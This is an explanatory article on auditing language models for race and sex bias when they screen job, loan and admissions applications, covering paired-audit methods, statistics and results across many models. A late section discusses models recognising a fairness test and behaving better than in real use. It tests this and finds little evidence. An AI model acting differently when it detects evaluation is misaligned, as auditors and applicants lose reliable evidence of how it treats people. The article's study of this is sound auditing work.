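# Language models in hiring, lending and admissions decisions

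## How does a language model screen applicants, and how is it tested for bias?

A language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of text and generates new text in response to text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Job applications, loan files and college essays consist mostly of text, so organisations that have to sort through thousands of them have begun to use language models for some of the work, such as summarising files, scoring them, recommending whom to interview and drafting the reasons for a refusal. Since about 2023, researchers have been testing whether the models treat applicants differently by race, sex or another protected trait. Most of the tests use a method that social scientists developed to detect discrimination by human employers.

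### One application, several ways to screen it

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a small but complete screening system around real applications for teaching jobs at a large public school district in Texas. As far as they know, the district itself used no algorithm. They had a résumé and a video interview, transcribed by software, for each of 801 applicants. Each application went to the model as one long input, called a prompt. It contained the job requirements, the résumé and the interview transcript, followed by instructions to write a prose summary of the candidate's qualifications, then score experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5 and give an overall recommendation from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". The summary comes before the scores because models tend to give better answers when they write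 intermediate text first. An employer using such a system still has to choose a cut-off, such as interviewing everyone with a 4 or a 5.

Other systems give a decision without a score. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models a posting's firm, job title, location and date, followed by a candidate's profile, and required a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero so that the same input should always produce the same answer.

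A lender usually needs a model to give reasons as well as a decision, because a refused borrower has to know what to fix before applying again. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) therefore had models approve or deny mortgage applications and explain each denial by choosing from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report to the government, such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history and collateral. An auditor can then also check whether applicants who were all refused were given different reasons.

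A system can also screen people without asking a model for any judgement at all. It converts the résumé and the job advertisement into embeddings, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *u* is the list for the résumé and *v* the list for the advertisement, the usual measure of their closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

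The employer sorts applicants by this similarity score. Scoring takes little enough computation to run on everyone who applies, but it measures how closely two texts resemble each other, not ability, and the employer gets no explanation of the score. The employer can instead put several candidates into a single prompt and request a ranking, but each candidate's place then depends on who else is in the batch. An employer can also combine these methods, using embeddings to narrow a large pool and a prompted model to rate the remaining candidates.

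### A score without a target

Lenders scored applicants by computer long before language models existed. A lender takes past loans that were either repaid or defaulted on and fits a statistical model that predicts the probability of default from the application. The lender can check these predictions against what borrowers do. Among those with a predicted risk of 5%, about one in twenty should default. Comparable models in hiring often predict something more subjective. The ones that Gaebler and colleagues describe learn from past applications that people have rated, and predict the rating a person would give, so they can pick up the raters' mistakes and prejudices as well as their good judgment.

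A prompted language model usually has no such target. Nobody has shown it which of the district's teachers turned out well. A 4 out of 5 reflects general patterns in the training text and the further training developers use to shape the model's answers, not a record of past hires or loans. Gaebler and colleagues concede that it is hard to determine how far the ratings in their study reflect qualifications. On informal inspection, the top-rated candidates had more experience and more polished interview answers. This is reassuring but falls far short of showing validity, which requires evidence that a score tracks job performance, repayment or whatever else the user wants to measure.

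### How many organisations do this

Surveys give only a rough idea of how widely language models are used, because they mostly cover AI in general. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI in recruiting, which includes scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements as well as screening. In lending, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 54% of industry respondents used AI in credit risk modelling, apparently counting pilot projects. Much of this is probably conventional statistics rather than language models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, which include language models, accounted for only 17% of AI uses, though that figure is now two years old.

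Admissions offices are well behind in adopting AI. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, found that fewer than 5% of colleges used AI to review written application materials in the 2024–25 cycle, while 16% were considering scoring them automatically. Of the roughly 2,800 institutions surveyed, 345 responded, so the true share could be somewhat different. It has probably risen since. Bloomberg's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions departments across the country turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts, including those at Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology.

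### The paired audit and where it came from

"Discrimination" covers two things in US law, and a test that detects one can miss the other. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others and whoever uses the rule cannot justify it. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites one lawsuit of each kind, both brought in 2019 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. In the disparate treatment case, a man said that staff at two branches of a retail chain had told him the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, a trucking company required every applicant to pass a physical abilities test, which allegedly had a disparate impact on women.

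The standard test for disparate treatment is the paired audit, also called a correspondence experiment. The auditor submits applications that differ only in one identity signal and compares the decisions. An identity signal is a detail, such as a name, pronoun, college or neighbourhood, that suggests race, sex or another protected trait.

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) explains why ordinary employment records can't settle whether employers discriminate. An employer sees far more of an applicant than a researcher does, so two people who look alike in survey data may look different to the person hiring. Earlier researchers tried to get around this by sending matched pairs of actors to job interviews. But no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose, which might have affected how they behaved. Training them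 also cost so much that studies used few pairs, so a single badly matched pair could distort the result.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers with paper résumés. They picked distinctively White and distinctively Black first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not identify that way. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned a Black name to one of each pair. Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. The gap, or difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, was 3.2 percentage points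 in favour of White names. They estimated that a White name raised the callback rate by as much as eight additional years of experience would. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with White names more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8%, while the rate for applicants with Black names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

For about 88% of the advertisements, employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody. The whole gap came from the other 157 advertisements, where employers favoured White names in 111 cases and Black names in 46.

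Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a much larger scale between 2019 and 2021. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, aiming for four pairs per job and up to 125 jobs per company, each job in a different county. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. (Gao and colleagues, who use the same design to test language models, give the gap as 1.6 points.) The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, with a false discovery rate of at most 5%, so about one of the 23 might be a mistake.

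On average, the companies in the study were about equally likely to contact men and women. But the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pools many jobs or systems can therefore find no average gap even when many applicants lose out because of their sex.

### From employers to models

A model is easier to audit than a person in one respect, because the auditor can submit the same application as many times as the budget allows, changing only the name. If each application is submitted in a separate session, the model has no access to the earlier ones. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so the field experiments had to send each employer different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences.

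Researchers have to edit more than the names, because other details in a real file can also signal race or sex. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every teaching application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns to match, replaced each applicant's college with one chosen at random from three large, diverse Texas universities, and removed mentions of a husband, a wife or being a mother or father. To check that the signals worked, they asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

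The statistics are simple for yes-or-no decisions. In an invented example, an auditor submits 1,000 applications to a model, each once under a White name and once under a Black name.

| Invented example: 1,000 pairs | Black-named version advances | Black-named version does not |
|---|---|---|
| **White-named version advances** | 300 | 40 |
| **White-named version does not** | 20 | 640 |

The White-named versions advance 340 times (34%) and the Black-named versions 320 times (32%), a gap of 2 percentage points. The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 32/34, or about 0.94.

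Could a gap of that size be luck? In 940 of the pairs the name made no difference, and those pairs contain no information about which group the model favours. McNemar's test, the usual one for this design, sets them aside and looks only at the 60 pairs with different decisions. If neither name had an advantage, those 60 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. With *b* for the pairs that favour only the White-named applicant and *c* for those that favour only the Black-named one, the version that Gao and colleagues use is

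$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|40-20|-1)^2}{60} = \frac{361}{60} \approx 6.0$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. If neither group had an advantage, a split at least this lopsided would turn up about once in 70 audits. The same 2-point gap can also mean very little. Had 340 pairs favoured only the White-named applicant and 320 only the Black-named one, the statistic would be 361/660, or about 0.55, with a p-value near 0.46. A model that erratic would have a serious problem, but the audit would give no good evidence of racial bias.

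Large audits need further precautions. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each of fourteen models, and with that many pairs, even a gap of 0.37 points favouring Black names is statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold. With fourteen models, one or so may pass that threshold by chance alone. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0036, and the 0.37-point gap is then no longer significant. Each job posting had four pairs, and answers about the same posting are likely to resemble each other, so Gao and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings instead of single pairs. Where a model gives ratings, auditors compare average scores instead, often in standard deviations.

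### What the pairs leave out

A paired audit changes only the signal in an applicant's file, but real applicants differ in many other ways. Suppose a model marks down any résumé with a two-year break in employment. It would penalize Emily and Greg equally, so a paired audit on names would find no bias. Among real applicants, though, the penalty would fall mostly on whichever group takes more career breaks. The break is then a proxy, a detail that seems neutral but is correlated with a protected trait.

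Hiding names doesn't remove this problem. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system would automatically pass a name-based audit if it removed names and pronouns before scoring. But when they gave the model real applicants' files without names and pronouns, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed, and models could still accurately infer race and sex from what remained.

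An auditor has to run the real, unedited applications and compare selection rates to learn how a model's decisions differ between groups in an actual applicant pool. Gaebler and colleagues also did this, using GPT-3.5, and the result depended on the cut-off. When only a score of 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. White applicants passed more often when the cut-off was 4 or above, and the groups passed at nearly equal rates when it was 3 or above. With 801 applicants, the estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones would not have shown whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

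## Do models favour résumés by race or sex?

Most language models released since 2024 show either no racial preference or a small one for Black names when screening résumés, and most slightly favour women over men, whereas an early audit found nearly the opposite.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which score a résumé by how closely its text resembles the job advertisement. All three were derived from Mistral-7B, a small open model. The researchers took 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names at the top of each résumé, always followed by Williams, a surname that Black and White Americans share about equally. They then checked whether one group made up more of each model's highest-scoring tenth of résumés than chance would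 explain. White names were significantly ahead in 85.1% of the 27 tests (three models, nine occupations) and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were ahead in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. When the tests compared only Black and White men, White names were ahead in all 27.

The 85.1% measures how often White names were ahead, not by how much. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed the data to estimate the size of the gap. For one of the models, they compared White and Black men among the 50 best-matching résumés for each job. The impact ratio, which is the smaller selection rate divided by the larger, averaged 0.763. In 55% of cases it fell below 0.8, a common warning line for discrimination. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because chance alone pushes the ratio below 1. If a coin toss decided which of two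 equal groups each of the 50 résumés came from, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time. The 27 wins out of 27 are more convincing, because chance would have favoured each group about equally often.

The results depended heavily on the choice of names. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to mirror the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in only 22.2%. So the models may have been reacting partly to how familiar a name was. If so, familiarity would be a proxy for race, and the models could also mark down a White applicant with an unusual name.

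### Chat models that score applicants

Chat models, which can rate an applicant in answer to a prompt, gave different results from the start.

The audit of teaching applications by Gaebler and colleagues covered eight chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the newest from early 2024. Across the models, female versions of applications scored moderately higher than male ones. Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. The Texas school district was unusually diverse, which might have led a model to prefer minority teachers, so the researchers reran GPT-3.5 with a mostly White district in West Virginia and got similar results. Giving the model only the résumé, without the interview, didn't change the pattern either. They later extended the audit to 11 models, and Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's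 *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the differences as often just a few percentage points.

An, Huang and colleagues tested five models on invented résumés in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), and described the final results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, added names that signalled race and sex, and had the models score them from 0 to 100. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3-70b. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men.

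GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than White men on a 100-point scale, White women 0.223 points higher, and Black men 0.303 points lower. Even these small differences can affect who advances, because many applicants score close to a cut-off. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely than White men to advance, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

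An audit of race alone would have missed most of these differences. If you average men's and women's scores within each racial group, White candidates lead by only about 0.07 points, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested also disadvantaged Black men most, and favoured Black women's names over Black men's in two-thirds of the tests.

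### The reversal across fourteen models

Gao and colleagues gave the same test to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, so older and newer models can be compared. The race test used 24,024 pairs, and thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman. The table gives each gap in percentage points and the group it favours.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Sex gap |
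|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | Not significant | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | Black, 0.37* | Not significant |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | Not significant | Women, 0.68 |
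| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | Black, 0.40* | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

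*\* No longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early.*

GPT-3.5-turbo was the one model that favoured White names. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The resulting gap of 2.12 percentage points almost equals the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among large US employers, but it made less relative difference to an applicant's chances. The employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of its candidates, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the employers. However, it rejected about 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of White-named ones, a sizeable relative difference.

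Seven of the thirteen newer models clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured White names. Most of the sex gaps were also small, but Claude 3 Haiku advanced only about a quarter of candidates and favoured women by 5.80 points, so its impact ratio was near 0.8.

This before-and-after comparison has only one model on the "before" side. Many of the others are small, cheap members of their families, and results can differ within a family. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap. Small models are worth testing because an employer with thousands of applications may well choose a cheap one, but we can learn little from them about the strongest models. The test was also unusually bare, because the researchers required one-word answers and switched off the reasoning that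 GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers. A model that first writes out a candidate's strengths and weaknesses might decide differently. No published audit seems to cover models released since the summer of 2026.

### Women ahead in selection, men ahead on pay

The preference for women looks much larger when a model has to choose between two people. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and had each model pick the better candidate. Rozado then showed the same CVs again with the names swapped, so that any difference in quality would cancel out. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 favoured women more often than chance would explain. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced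 the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man.

The models chose women 56.9% of the time, a gap of 13.8 points in women's favour and more than twice the largest gap in Gao and colleagues' table. But in a separate experiment, when the models rated each of the same CVs on its own from 1 to 10, women's lead was negligible. A model forced to choose between two candidates can't call a tie, so a very slight leaning can decide the result. Most of the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, which suggests that many of the choices were close. Employers will probably see larger gaps if they have a model compare candidates directly than if they have it score them one at a time.

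The preference also depends on what the candidate stands to gain or lose. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) had twenty models choose between a man and a woman in twelve situations where people would want to be picked, such as a promotion, and twelve where they would not, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models chose women in 56.4% of the favourable decisions and men in only 51.3% of the unfavourable ones. A general preference for women would have produced similar figures for both. Differences by ethnicity were tiny in the favourable decisions and disappeared when names were the only signal of ethnicity.

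When models estimate pay, they can favour men instead. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got the higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

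Names were only part of the reason. The researchers had also described men and women in the different terms people often use for them, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. In a further experiment with 300 résumés and four models, they varied this wording separately from the name line, which held the name, a title such as Mr. or Mrs., and pronouns.

The masculine wording raised the salary estimate for every model in both roles. A male name line raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, by $911 to $1,208, but for only one in the expert role. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total difference. It had no detectable effect for GPT-4o-mini in either role, so that model's higher salary estimates for men seem to come from the adjectives and other descriptions, which a test that changes only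 names would miss.

Differences by race were less consistent. On average, the Asian versions ranked highest and the White and Native American ones lowest. But when the researchers asked four models to identify the group, they recognised the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The low ranking of the White versions is therefore poor evidence of bias against White applicants.

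### When the name changes the summary

Recruiters may see only a model's summary of a résumé, not a score. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, under names from eight groups defined by race and sex. Each summary contained three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the candidate suited the job. Changing the name barely affected the factual sentences and usually had little effect on the fourth, but occasionally the fourth changed a lot. For one chief executive candidate, Llama-3.1-8B described an ability under an Asian woman's name ("the ability to direct staff") but apparent experience under a Black man's ("staff management" and "fiscal accountability").

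To test whether such wording could affect a decision, the researchers had two of the same four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate candidates' fit for the job from 1 to 10. When the models read the résumé itself, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence of summaries written by Gemma, no group had a consistent advantage, but individual candidates' scores were less stable, varying by two points or more across the eight names in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it read the résumé. With Gemma as the judge, the figures were 20.6% and 8.1%. With the full summary, they were 5.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 8.3% for Gemma, so the summary's three factual sentences seem to make the scores more stable.

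Much of this instability is noise. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name sharply changed the tone of the fourth sentence, running the model again with the same name also changed it sharply. Comparing group averages would not reveal this problem, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of an arbitrary choice of words. Generating each summary twice is an easy way to find many of these cases, and the auditor doesn't need to know anyone's race or sex.

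### Japan and India

Most hiring audits use American names and English résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women also appears in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. The researchers converted 60 finance and healthcare résumés into the standard Japanese format, the *rirekisho*, and gave each one twelve male and twelve female names, all with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, were prompted in Japanese to score the candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.162 points higher on average. GPT-4o favoured women most, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference. Removing the name nearly eliminated the advantage.

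The women's advantage appeared for all four jobs tested: finance manager, doctor, secretary and nurse. That is some evidence that the models don't just match women to jobs that women usually do. But the résumés came from JobFair, an English-language collection, and Claude had translated and reformatted them. They described Western careers in a Japanese layout, without the photograph that a *rirekisho* normally includes. Hoffstedde and colleagues recount that in the original JobFair audit, seven of ten models scored men significantly lower in at least one industry.

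Models favoured men in a study of Indian job advertisements. For *Who Gets the Callback?*, Rochana Chaturvedi and Sugat Chaturvedi had six mid-sized open models choose between equally qualified men and women, using 332,044 advertisements from a government job portal. They ran more than 40 million simulations, according to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025). Techstrong.ai's *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men* reports that women got significantly fewer callbacks, especially for better-paid jobs. An average preference for women in US tests therefore doesn't mean that models will favour women everywhere, or for better-paid jobs.

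### Did post-training cause the reversal?

The usual explanation for the newer pattern is post-training, the later stage of training, when developers shape a model's answers, partly by rewarding the ones that human raters prefer. Internet text contains a lot of prejudice against Black people and women. If developers trained their models hard against repeating it, they may have made the models favour those groups instead. Gao and colleagues infer this from the timing. OpenAI's models, for example, favoured White names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, but showed no significant gap in 2026, which might mean that developers first overcorrected and then improved their methods. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues offer post-training as a hypothesis in the later version of their teaching study, but say that the cause is unclear.

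None of these studies tests this explanation, though it's a reasonable guess. Newer models differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in their training text, size and design as well as in their post-training. OpenAI had also already post-trained GPT-3.5-turbo, so the explanation requires that developers changed how they post-train models, and the audits contain no evidence about that.

Gao and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, a pattern one would expect if both preferences had the same cause. The correlation between the race and sex gaps across the thirteen models is only about 0.3, and it essentially disappears without GPT-3.5-turbo, falling to about −0.07 among the other twelve.

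Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, but An and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both found that it favoured women, so it isn't clear that the direction of the sex gap ever reversed. The open models in the Indian study had also been through post-training, yet they favoured men overall.

Researchers could test directly whether post-training causes the preference for Black or female names by giving the same pairs of applications to one model before and after post-training. Some developers publish both versions, so outside researchers could run the test. The earlier version may not answer a hiring question sensibly, but researchers could compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If the preference appeared only in the later version, post-training would be the likely cause.

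### Disability, pregnancy and age

There is much less evidence on other protected traits. According to Keita and colleagues, Glazko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when they added disability-related awards to it. Wilson and Caliskan report that the résumés with these awards came first in only 25% of cases. An extra award should help a candidate if it has any effect, so GPT-4 seems to have penalised the disability that the awards revealed.

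*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier tests of résumé screening by the same 2023 version of ChatGPT. One found extensive bias by race and sex, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

Age is the largest omission. Gao and colleagues kept it the same within each pair, and Keita and colleagues gave all twelve versions of a résumé the same age band, so neither audit could detect age bias. Keita and colleagues cite a review of nearly all the hiring experiments on human employers published between 2005 and 2020, which found discrimination against older and disabled applicants at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. Age is also hard to hide, because graduation dates and career length reveal it even when the applicant leaves out a date of birth.

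## Why do audits of similar models disagree?

Audits differ in the kind of decision they test and in how they signal identity. The gaps in recent models are also mostly small, so a flaw in an audit can easily produce a larger gap. Even studies of the same model conflict. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and other models favoured women and minorities, while two other 2024 studies, by Lippens and by Armstrong and colleagues, found that GPT-3.5 penalised them.

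### Rating people and ranking them

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the format of the question could explain such conflicts, using appeals for charity instead of job applications. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and added names that signalled four racial groups and two sexes. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked small sets, and divided $10,000 among the people in a set.

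In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White ones, Hispanic claimants may have been slightly behind, and Black claimants were level. An auditor would have reported favouritism towards Asian claimants if they had collected only ratings, but a penalty if they had collected only rankings. Both effects are tiny. A loss of 0.067 positions means dropping one place in about one in fifteen rankings.

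When the appeals in a set were identical except for the names, nearly every model split the money equally. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving the claimants different stories, rotated so that no race had better stories overall. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gaps regardless of direction, and random variation raises such an average. The reason for the hardship mattered much more than the name, with people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, getting $469 more than those who had caused it themselves, such as by quitting.

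Format can't explain every conflict, though. The three studies of GPT-3.5 above all had it rate applicants one at a time.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency). They sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field they took 12 invented files from another audit, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), and put each of 40 names on every file. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked files in sets of four, with ties allowed.

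The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and of women against men, across three formats and three fields. None was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether the difference between Black and White names in hiring changed direction between ratings and rankings. They found no sign that it did, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a reversal of the size Lukk reported. The choice of test was also slightly odd, since Lukk's clearest penalty in rankings was for Asian names.

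| Field | Black names' advantage in ratings, in points (95% interval) | Smallest ranking difference the study could reliably detect, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.074, after extra data collection |
| Lending | 0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.232 |

A small advantage for Black names in ratings may well be real. The hiring figure is about half of Lukk's, and four of the five models showed an advantage in the same direction. The lending result is stronger, with a p-value of roughly 0.0025. That would be convincing in a study with one test, but with 36 tests, a single result has to fall below about 0.0014 to stand out. Morla and colleagues also found a small effect in this direction in hiring, with White men's names scoring lowest, but they used the same files, so this isn't fully independent support. An advantage of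 0.047 points amounts to raising about one applicant in 21 by a single point. The advantage may also depend on the settings. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models reason before answering, it fell from 0.075 points to 0.009 in hiring.

In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the five models together favoured White names by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues had found that one of these models, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by 1.04 points. The choice of files might explain the difference. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the applicant is borderline, and a set of 12 files may contain few such applicants.

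### How much the null result excludes

An audit may find no gap because the model has none or because the audit is too weak to detect one. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. So the method detects large disparities, but this check doesn't show that it would detect one as small as Lukk's.

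Equivalence tests provide better evidence. An ordinary test checks whether a gap differs from zero, and failing to find a difference proves little. In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and then checks whether the whole 90% interval around the estimate lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as margins. For hiring ratings, they could exclude any difference above 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090.

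For rankings, their first estimate was too imprecise, so they showed the models 600 more sets of résumés. They disclosed that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. Across all 750 sets, Black names had an advantage of 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, so the far end of the 90% interval was

$$0.008 + 1.645 \times 0.027 \approx 0.052$$

which is inside the margin of 0.067. That excludes a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, at least for Black names. In lending and triage, a penalty that small could have gone unnoticed.

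They also reran Lukk's appeals on the five models. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal might be specific to charity appeals, or it might come partly from forcing models to rank people without ties, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not do.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model detects that a request is a fairness test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used four kinds of ranking set, two of them disguised by mixing stronger and weaker files. One of the disguised kinds was a placebo in which all four names suggested the same race and sex. The researchers compared made-up groups within it to learn how often their analysis would find a gap where none existed. In a separate session, they showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was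 for, either as an open question or with a list of possible answers.

| Files in the set | What the names signalled | Sets tied | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | One race and sex | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Stronger and weaker | Four races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
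| Stronger and weaker (placebo) | One race and sex | 0% | 5% | 74% |

Models chose "a test of fairness" slightly more often for the placebo sets, which contained no racial comparison, than the 70% in the third row. The 70% therefore doesn't show that models recognized the test despite the disguise. Apparently, offering that answer as an option was enough to suggest it.

The models gave otherwise identical files a tie whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby, so the ties are poor evidence that models hide a racial preference when they notice a test. The same result weakens Lukk's argument that equal splitting is specific to race and sex. Lukk compared sets of claimants who differed in race or sex with sets whose claimants gave different causes for their hardship, which could be a legitimate reason for a model to pay them different amounts. Lukk accepts that an equal split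 may be the right answer when only the names differ. Auditors can't learn about a model's preferences from a comparison that always ends in a tie.

### Gaps that the audit creates

In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This order effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but Vohra and Ravikiran could not establish that the order effect was larger.

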